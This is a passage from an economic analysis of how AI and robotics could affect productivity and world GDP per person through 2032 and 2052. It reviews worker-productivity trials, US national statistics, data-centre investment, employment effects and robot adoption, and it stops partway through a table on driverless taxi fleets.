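The two kinds of gain differ little in 2032 but a lot in 2052. Cunningham describes a 2023 calculation by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that includes both. They supposed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which raises output by 18% over ten years. They also added a permanent one percentage point to annual growth from faster innovation. The table applies their numbers to world GDP per person from the end of 2026, only as an illustration.

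| Path | 2032 | 2036 | 2052 | Growth in 2052 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | $21,300 | $23,100 | $31,700 | 2% |
| One-time gain of 18% over ten years | $23,600 | $27,200 | $37,400 | 2% |
| One extra point of growth every year | $22,600 | $25,500 | $40,900 | 3% |
| Both | $25,000 | $30,000 | $48,200 | 3% |

In 2032 the one-time gain looks better than the lasting one, but the lasting gain would overtake it in the early 2040s. With the one-time gain, world growth per person is 3.7% a year in 2032 and would drop back to 2% after 2036. A forecaster who projected the 3.7% rate forward would expect about $48,800 per person in 2052, which is too high. Even both gains together would leave the world well short of $60,000 per person.

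The same problem limits what extreme change by 2030 would imply for 2052. If every country eventually got the 32% gain and nothing followed it, world GDP per person would reach about $42,000. To reach $60,000 through a one-time gain alone, AI that only assisted workers would have to more than triple people's productivity at every cognitive task, even if capital grew as fast as output and cognitive work were as common worldwide as in the United States. Automation could reach $60,000 with a smaller gain per task because it frees people to do other work.

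A one-time gain can also keep growing for a long time if machines keep improving at the tasks they take over, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of all cognitive work by 2030, and at the final year's pace it would take over the rest in less than three years. After that, growth could stay high only if AI kept getting much better at work it already did, or if machines moved into physical work too.

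## Experiments on workers using AI

The saving per task in most of these estimates comes from trials that compare workers who have an AI tool with workers who don't. Early trials usually found large gains. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, give a range from about 15% in customer support to 56% in a coding exercise. But the gains tend to shrink as researchers measure something closer to the finished product, and sometimes researchers can't detect any.

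### Customer support and online sales

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 technical support agents while the agents' employer gradually introduced an assistant built on an early GPT model. The assistant suggested replies, and agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour. Customer satisfaction hardly changed on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, apparently because the assistant passed on the best agents' methods.

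Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a later assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company randomly gave some of its chat agents a tool that diagnosed a customer's problem and drafted a solution, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Chats became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change significantly. Agents with low ratings before the trial improved most. The top fifth got worse in ways that a count of chats per hour would not show. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back, perhaps because the tool led them to spend longer away from each chat while they handled others.

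Fang and colleagues measured how AI tools affected sales in seven randomized trials on a large international shopping site between September 2023 and June 2024. A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%, but shoppers in the comparison group had no live help. Better search and product descriptions raised sales by 2–3%, and AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. The four applications that worked brought in about $5 a year per customer, and the effects were stronger among new and infrequent shoppers.

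The site kept its prices and other inputs the same, so it earned more from the same resources. The economy as a whole probably gained less, because some of that money would otherwise have gone to other shops.

### Why METR's results changed

The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers still believed that AI had made them faster, and misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

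A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, but both confidence intervals include zero.

These figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to the group without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful.

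*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports this explanation but doesn't suggest a very large missing effect. It estimates that AI made developers 6% faster across the whole sample and 12% faster on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. But no reanalysis can measure AI's effect on tasks that developers never submitted.

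Surveys give much higher numbers. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their AI use. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the extra value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an attractive dashboard for a small dataset. Even the lower figures may be too high, given how badly developers judged their own speed in 2025. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see public results from only two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

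All participants use AI in METR's latest experimental design, but the model varies. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make an AI training program run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers one task and doesn't compare AI with working unaided. Still, a gap that large between two models suggests that the slowdown of early 2025 is now a poor guide to the effect of current models.

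### More code, but how many more products?

Software developers were among the first to use AI agents heavily, so their work is a good place to look for effects on final output. A coding agent plans, writes and tests code over many steps with little supervision. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026. Those who took up the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. A pull request is a batch of code changes that colleagues review before it joins the main program.

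Microsoft's engineers chose whether to use the agents, so the 24% gain depends on how well the researchers estimated what users would have done without the agents. The gain is also on top of any from simpler AI tools, which these engineers had been able to use for years. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. AI agents considerably increased the amount of code, but the number of finished items in the firms' project trackers rose so little that the true effect could be zero. The items did not become larger either. The delay was in code review, which took longer and sent more changes back for revision.

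Two other studies find a similar pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on developers who use AI. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomized trial that gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and followed them for six months in total.

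| Study | Early stage of the work | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | 20–30% more code | No clear rise in finished items, and at most 12% |
| MIT Sloan, on Demirer and colleagues | Up to 180% more coding activity | 50% more projects, 30% more releases |
| Anthropic | 14% more projects started | No more papers submitted or posted |

A 30% increase in software releases adds almost nothing to GDP if nobody uses the new software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the popular app stores, but no matching rise in downloads or reviews.

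The result for social scientists could understate the full effect of AI. Six months is a short time to start and finish an academic paper. Many people in the comparison group also used AI, so the trial measures the effect of somewhat more AI use. For example, 25% of the comparison group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those who received Claude Code.

### Who gains most

In several of these trials the weakest performers gained most, and an experiment outside any firm had a similar result. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. Participants did better with the assistant, and those with less education improved much more.

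But inexperience alone doesn't guarantee a gain. In a trial of people studying a technical subject, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. The gains depended on how well people could get useful answers from the AI and check them, and those who were bad at this gained little or even did worse.

Some of the gain may also come from workers learning less. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 52 developers completed a coding task and then took a test of how well they understood it. Those with AI help scored lower, except when they had used it to explain things instead of delegating the work. This would matter less if AI's work no longer needed checking, but until then companies need people who can spot its mistakes.

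### From a faster task to a more productive job

Suppose a worker spends eight hours of a 40-hour week writing reports, and AI cuts the time for each report by 40%. The reports now take 4.8 hours and the other work still takes 32, so a normal week's work takes 36.8 hours. If the worker spends all 3.2 hours saved on more of the same mix of work, output rises by 8.7%. Two ordinary losses reduce this gain further.

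| | Hours needed for the old week's work | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts report writing by 40% | 36.8 | 8.7% |
| Checking and correcting the reports takes an hour | 37.8 | 5.8% |
| Only half of the remaining time saved goes into more work | 37.8 | 2.9% |

If AI wrote perfect reports instantly, output could still rise by only 25%, because the other 32 hours of work would remain. This is the weak-links argument applied to a single job. Even if every worker in the world got the 2.9% gain, it would equal only about 16 months of the extra growth in a light take-off.

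Using the wrong figure for the share of work that AI speeds up can greatly exaggerate the total gain. In a note on its own staff, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings. It puts the total gain at 2.5 times, which is correct for that day because the same work would have taken 20 hours without AI. But if the researcher split their time evenly before AI, and the job still needs the same ratio of coding to meetings, eight hours of work now takes five, a gain of only 1.6 times.

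The note also shows how much people's choice of tasks can distort the figures. METR examined 5,305 sessions in which seven of its employees used Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they finished the work 1.5 to 13 times as fast. It treats these figures as a rough upper limit because people turn to AI when they expect it to help, and some of what they do with it has little value. In an internal survey at Anthropic, employees said they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it.

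Korinek and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their national estimates by applying the gain only to the individual pieces of work that people do with AI. But they still need to know the average gain per piece of work, which can't be determined from selected tasks.

Measures of time saved leave out the cost of using AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that the heaviest AI user at Meta may have cost the company more than $1.4 million in 30 days. That case is extreme, but a firm gains little from saving an hour of an engineer's time if the computing costs nearly as much as the engineer's pay for that hour.

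Any remaining gain may not appear in the firm's revenue. If AI lets every translation agency work more cheaply, competition will probably push prices down and pass most of the benefit to customers. Real GDP corrects for the lower prices, but it rises only if customers buy more translation, or if the translators and money this frees produce something else. A study of one agency would miss these effects. It might find higher revenue because the agency had taken customers from its rivals, or unchanged revenue because every agency had cut its prices.

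These losses help explain why individual workers can report large gains while *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds only a small effect on American productivity so far.

### Why trials may miss much of the effect

Most trials add AI to a job and leave the rest of the organization unchanged. A similar trial of electric motors around 1900 would have missed the gains from redesigning factories around them. Chen and Stratton's code-review bottleneck may also be temporary. Firms could have AI check routine changes and send only the risky ones to people, and Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease such bottlenecks. Nobody has shown how much output would rise if firms did this. Some software, such as programs that control medical devices, may still need human review for a long time.

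METR's trials also had developers work on one task at a time, whereas agents can work on several at once. Among the seven employees in METR's note, the one who saved the most time averaged 2.3 main agents running, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. With so few people, this is only suggestive, and some of the extra tasks may have been worth little.

Anthropic, which has reorganized around coding agents, reports a far larger effect. It said in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what individual researchers there achieve. That is much less than eightfold, but many times the 12% limit that Chen and Stratton found for the average firm. Anthropic sells these agents and has unusually skilled users, so its experience is a poor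 guide to the average firm today, though it could be more relevant to other software firms once they have reorganized.

Trials of AI assistance can't measure what happens when AI takes over the work, which is their largest omission. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that people in simple jobs may end up merely supervising AI, or lose the work altogether. In the report writer example, suppose an agent takes over the reports completely and needs one hour of checking. The old week's work then takes 33 hours, and output can rise by 21%. If agents take over three-fifths of the job and need three hours of checking, the work takes 19 hours and output can more than double. Once AI does a task well, the share of the job it can take over matters more than how much faster it gets. Doubling output this way in nearly every job in the world would be enough to reach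 $60,000 per person in 2052.

Agents can't yet do this reliably, even in office work. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges accepted only 3.3% of the freelance projects completed by four earlier AI systems. Newer models do better, but their work still needs careful inspection. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although they included the two models with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Such models can still save an employee a lot of time, but someone has to check and finish their work.

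## Economic statistics on AI up to late 2026

The United States has spent heavily on AI and has the leading AI companies, so a national gain in productivity should probably appear there first. American output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, compared with average growth of 2.2% a year since 1947, according to *Productivity and Costs* (2026) from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). That growth is healthy, but it does not look like the start of a light take-off.

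### Has American productivity sped up?

The table gives growth in output per hour from the same release, in per cent a year. The nonfarm business sector covers most of the economy outside farming and government.

| Period | Nonfarm business | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average (since 1947; manufacturing since 1987) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
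| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but the timing doesn't match the spread of AI well. Carollo and colleagues, who work at the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), conclude that most of the pickup came before generative AI spread. Over the past year, when far more people were using AI, growth was only 0.1 points above its average since 2019. The 2007 to 2019 cycle is also a low baseline because it includes the financial crisis and a slow recovery.

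Economist Alex Imas, who with Ben Moll doubts that double-digit growth is near, wrote in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the newest national data, after large revisions, showed signs of gains from AI. In early 2026 BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised estimated average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that an AI expert at Stanford argued that productivity growth had doubled in 2025.

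The figures published since then have varied too much to settle the matter. Productivity grew at an annualized rate of only 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported in June, but 4.9% in the third. (An annualized rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year.) The third quarter alone accounts for half of the past year's gain. BLS first estimated growth at 3.6% for that quarter and 2.1% for the year (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the quarterly figure within weeks.

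Comparing industries is a better test of whether AI is driving growth than watching total productivity. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sort industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity seems to have grown faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services), but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. If AI were already driving growth, the most exposed industries should be pulling further ahead.

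The most encouraging figure for optimists is the 5.0% rise in output per hour at nonfinancial corporations over the year. But it covers only one year and one part of the economy, and output per hour in the business sector as a whole rose less than half as much.

GDP growth is even easier to misread. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that American GDP grew at an annualized rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. That rate measures total output in one country for three months, so it isn't comparable to the 4.2% of a light take-off. The rate was 2.2% in the second quarter. Brown (2026) shows in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that it ranged from about zero to 4% in 2025. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cites an early estimate of 2.9% for the final quarter of 2026.

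### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP when companies spend money building it and when people use it to produce more. So far, economists have much clearer evidence of the first effect.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that the boom in building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman, an economist at Harvard, counted only the spending above its earlier trend, which was 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and put it into the Fed's model of the economy.

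Imports explain most of the difference. When an American company buys $100 of foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP doesn't change. Furman assumed that companies import 75% of the extra equipment and buildings. The rise in AI companies' share prices has also made households richer and more willing to spend. Including this effect, the total is about 0.6% of GDP. The boom started in mid-2024, so it has added somewhat under 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

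These estimates could easily be too low. Furman warns in *What If?*, a page of similar simulations, that the Fed's model tends to show small responses to any change. The import share is also uncertain, and Carollo and colleagues put it at only about half, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on their paper. At that share, the American-made part of the extra spending would be about 0.65% of GDP instead of 0.3%.

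Imports are not deducted from world GDP, because a chip that the United States imports counts as output in Taiwan or South Korea. All of the extra American spending therefore counts, and it equals about 0.2–0.3% of world output, depending on how currencies are converted. This figure overstates the gain, because many of the workers and factories involved would otherwise have made something else.

There are signs of this crowding out in the United States. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman's figures. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Fed, says AI companies' demand for capital raises the cost of finance for everyone else. The boom is also raising prices. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that AI was adding to demand and inflation (Schneider 2026, *Fed's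 Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Widespread gains from using AI should eventually push prices down by making goods and services cheaper to produce.

Construction can add to growth only while spending keeps rising. If spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, Furman's simulation shows GDP about 0.45% higher by the end of 2028, with little further gain. If the boom and the rise in AI share prices both reverse, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the following year.

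AI spending could still rise a lot. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that it will average 3.6% of American GDP from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or telecommunications booms took. But five big technology companies expect to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, up from $97 billion in 2020. For the first time, this exceeds the cash from their operations, so further growth will depend on how much lenders and outside investors expect AI to earn.

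Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gain from using AI. He believes a small gain has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Many users, few hours

In September 2023, 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share had reached about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). It then jumped to about 18%, mainly because the Bureau began asking about AI use in any part of the business. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) also gives 18% for the end of 2025. By December 2026 the share was about a quarter, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

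Other surveys give much higher numbers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Estimates depend on the wording of the question and the weight given to large firms, which use AI more than small ones.

The surveys agree more closely that most people use AI little. Executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. Companies tend to use AI in a few functions, such as marketing or IT, and relatively few use it in research and development, where it might contribute most to long-run growth.

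Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, and that share was flat.

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity with investors. But people seem to overestimate AI's benefits. In a survey of American executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) that measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. Software developers in METR's first trial also overestimated AI's effect on their productivity.

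The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5 percentage points a year. They also expect to cut employment by 0.7%, so their firms' output would rise by only 0.8%. GDP per person would rise by the full productivity gain only if the people they no longer employ found equally productive work elsewhere. Even if the whole world achieved the full gain, it would provide less than a quarter of the extra growth needed for a light take-off.

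### Jobs and labour's share of income

Few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of businesses said AI had raised their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had lowered it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, although far fewer firms were using AI then.

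The strongest evidence of an effect concerns young workers. According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues cite a study in which employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to older people in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing existing ones. This fits the idea that AI does simple, well-documented tasks more easily than work that relies on experience.

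A weak job market is the main rival explanation. The Fed governor Michael Barr noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that the United States had created almost no net jobs over the previous year, while its labour force had barely grown. Beginners suffer most when firms stop hiring, and the technology companies that employ many of them had hired heavily during the pandemic. The study's comparison with other occupations reduces this problem, but it can't rule out a slump that happened to hit entry-level office jobs hardest. AI probably explains some of the fall. But these workers are a small share of the labour force, and job losses don't by themselves raise output.

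Theories of automation predict that more income will go to the owners of capital as machines take over tasks, and labour's share of income has fallen in line with that prediction. Pay and benefits were 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947.

The fall in the share is hard to attribute to AI because it began around 2000, long before generative AI. The share also falls when profits surge for other reasons, and nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7% over the past year. If the fall is cyclical, much of it should reverse when profits weaken. If AI is the cause, the fall should be largest in the industries that use AI most and should last through a recession.

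### The productivity J-curve

Optimists can explain weak results with an argument that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson made in 2021. They argued that a major new technology can make measured productivity dip before it climbs, in the shape of a J. Firms first have to retrain people, redesign their work and put their data in order. Statisticians count the wages for making these changes as a cost but don't count the improved organization as output. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies the idea to AI.

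Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing $100,000 a year. For one year, five of them stop their normal work and reorganize the firm around AI. Sales and measured productivity both fall by 5%, although the five have built something useful. The next year all 100 do their normal work and produce $110,000 each. Measured productivity rises by 16%, but the true improvement is 10%. The statistics understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it afterwards.

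The delay could last for years, as it did with electricity and computers. But the J-curve can hide a gain only as large as the growth in uncounted investment. For it to hide one percentage point of American growth a year for three years, firms would by the end have to be spending an extra 3% of GDP, about $1 trillion a year, on reorganization that no statistic captures. That is more than all the spending on the data-centre boom, and it can't include most software or research, because GDP already counts those as investment. Executives use AI for 1.5 hours a week, so a hidden gain of a few tenths of a percentage point a year is much more plausible.

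People have also used the J-curve to explain opposite results. The Stanford expert argued in February 2026 that the "harvest phase" had begun. In October, Messer (2026) argued in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that productivity statistics still showed almost no effect and that the breakout would take five to eight years. If that period is counted from the release of ChatGPT, the gains should be visible by the end of 2030. Messer founded an AI company, so the forecast deserves little weight, but it can be checked.

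### What GDP leaves out

Another possible explanation is that GDP misses AI's benefits. About half of American adults used AI outside work in 2025, mostly to find information and to write, and many paid nothing for it. Earlier technologies had similar benefits. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites research that found large gains to households from online shopping and good internet access.

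These benefits would have to be very large to hide a take-off. If half of American adults each got $1,000 a year of uncounted value from AI, the total would be about 0.4% of GDP. To hide the extra 2.2 percentage points of growth in a light take-off, each user's benefit would have to rise by about $5,500 every year.

GDP can also miss gains inside businesses, especially in services. Suppose AI lets law firms halve the price of a contract, and they sell as many as before. Real output hasn't changed. But if statisticians fail to record the lower price, they will see revenue halve and conclude that output did too. Soto and colleagues also point out that AI's contribution can appear in the output of the industries that buy it, which makes it hard to trace. That affects how GDP is divided among industries much more than it affects the total.

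Some of what GDP leaves out doesn't matter for the Metaculus question, because forecasters were predicting measured GDP per person. Free tutoring or medical advice, for example, could make life much better without moving that figure closer to $60,000.

### Signs that would tell the explanations apart

Soto and colleagues suggest watching for lasting changes in hiring for jobs exposed to AI, productivity gains linked to investment, and a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries. The table uses these and similar signs to show what would count against each explanation.

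| Explanation | What should happen by about 2030 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI has mainly caused a building boom | GDP growth weakens when data-centre spending levels off | Productivity growth keeps rising after spending levels off |
| Firms are on the low part of a J-curve | Firms that reorganized early become clearly more productive than similar firms that didn't | They reorganized years ago and are no further ahead |
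| GDP misses most of the benefit | People would demand large sums to give up free AI, and spend less on tutoring, translation and advice | People value free AI at little more than the price of a cheap subscription |
| The pickup comes from earlier trends or the business cycle | Productivity growth drops back towards 1.5%, in exposed and unexposed industries alike | Growth stays above 2.3% through a downturn, led by exposed industries |

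More than one of these explanations can be right. For example, a building boom could end in 2028 just as firms begin to benefit from reorganizing.

### How far the figures constrain 2032

National statistics are too imprecise to detect the roughly 0.3% gain in TFP that the task-based estimates imply so far. The revision to hours in early 2026 alone raised the level of output per hour by about 1.2%. The lack of a clear AI effect is therefore what one would expect if the gains on each task were real but people used AI for few tasks.

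A large effect is much harder to reconcile with the data. Suppose AI caused all of the 0.8-point pickup in American productivity growth from the start of 2023 onwards, which is very generous because the pickup began earlier. American output would then be about 3% higher than without AI, and world output about 0.5% higher. A light take-off would add more than that to world output in three months. AI's true effect could be larger only if productivity growth without AI would have fallen well below its 2007–2019 rate, or if a lot of output has gone unmeasured.

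The world has therefore made no early gains on the fast path to 2032. If growth per person stays near 2% through 2026 and jumps to 4.2% in 2027, it will average 3.3% over the decade, and world GDP per person will reach about $24,200 in 2032. Had 4.2% growth started in 2022, the figure would be $26,400. Reaching that level would now take growth of 5.7% a year from 2027 to 2032, which is faster than the 2021 rebound.

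The 2026 figures do not rule out rapid growth at the end of the decade. They mostly describe an economy in which people used AI lightly, often with older models. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027. The first official figures could also fail to show a boom, as they did in the 1990s. But a late start would leave very little time to affect the level in 2032. If world growth is still 2% at the end of 2029, reaching $26,400 three years later would require growth of 9.5% a year.

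## Robots and the automation of physical work

So far AI has mostly affected work that people do on computers, but nearly two-fifths of American workers don't have cognitive jobs. They mainly build, repair, drive, cook, clean, farm or look after people. The share is larger worldwide, since about a quarter of the world's workers farm. These figures probably understate the amount of physical work, because nurses and dentists count as professionals.

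Automating physical work matters little for growth by 2032 but a great deal for growth by 2052. Software could spread through offices fairly quickly, but the work it can't do would then limit growth. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios to 2030 leave out rapid progress in robotics, but a forecast for 2052 has to include it.

### What industrial robots have added to growth

Most industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint, assemble or move things in factories. *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) gives the best-known estimate of their effect on growth. It studied 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007, using data on 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing (Graetz and Michaels, 2015, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*). Industries may buy more robots because they are already thriving, which could make the robots' effect look larger than it is. To reduce this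 problem, Graetz and Michaels predicted robot use from how well each industry's tasks suited robots. They found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, raised total factor productivity and lowered prices.

At its peak, steam added about as much to British growth. But rich countries produce only about half of world output, so the same gain in all of them would add less than 0.2 percentage points to world growth, compared with the extra 2.2 points needed for a light take-off.

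Even 0.36 points seems too high. Over 14 years it adds up to about 5% of output. In 2007 the world had only about a million industrial robots, and the 17 countries produced roughly $30 trillion. Each robot was therefore yielding at least $1.5 million a year if the estimate applies to whole economies, or $500,000 if it applies only to the industries in the study and these made up a third of output. A robot arm costs tens of thousands of dollars, so companies would have been giving up very large profits by not buying many more. It seems more likely that industries with many robots also improved in other ways, and that the estimate includes some of those gains.

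### Effects on jobs and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, areas where people live and work. Zones whose industries adopted more robots after 1990 had followed similar trends to other zones before then. In their working paper, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.18–0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25–0.5%. The published version gives 0.2 points and 0.42%, which MIT Sloan translates into about 400,000 lost jobs. According to Robohub, each extra robot replaced about 3.3 workers nationally from 1990 to 2007.

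Other studies found less harm to employment. *Robots at Work*, by Graetz and Michaels, reports no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it shrank. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots between 1994 and 2014. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that bought robots later employed more people, while competitors without robots cut jobs.

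These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. A firm can expand by taking customers from its rivals, and a town can lose jobs while the country gains them elsewhere. German employers also often retrained their existing workers. The American results are still a reason for caution when forecasting GDP per person, because if a robot replaces three people who then stay out of work, output per hour rises much more than output per person.

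### Factories and warehouses

Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The number in use rose 9% to 5 million. The federation expects installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year.

All of the growth in 2025 came from China, where installations rose 20% to 354,000. In the rest of the world they stayed at just under 250,000, as declines in Japan and Germany offset increases in the United States and India. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics, car and metal or machinery factories installed more than 70% of China's robots. These factories make standard products in large numbers, which suits robots that repeat the same movements.

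South Korea may show how widely factories can use industrial robots. It has 1,066 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 152 worldwide, according to the federation's *Press Releases* (2026). Korean installations have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019, although new car plants may raise them from 2027. If factories everywhere reached the Korean level, the world would have about 35 million industrial robots, about seven times as many as now. Most physical work would still be unaffected because it takes place outside factories.

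Robots are spreading faster in warehouses. Suppliers sold 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, up 21%, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), another release from the federation. These robots mainly carry goods around buildings, including factories and hospitals. The sales figures don't show how much human work the robots replace.

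### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot could in principle use tools, stairs and doorways built for people, so nobody would have to redesign the workplace. Companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025. Institutions and companies bought most of them to help develop and improve AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026).

The federation says most current uses of humanoids are specialized and often depend on a person controlling the robot remotely. It also sees no strong business case for them yet, particularly in industry. That judgment deserves some weight because the federation represents companies that would profit from selling humanoids. It doesn't publish a count of humanoids doing paid work without an operator, but even if all 7,000 did, they would barely affect output.

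### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the best example of robots doing varied physical work in public. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). By October 2026, it served 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The table shows its largest fleets at the start of September (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*).

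| Area | Vehicles | Service area, square miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
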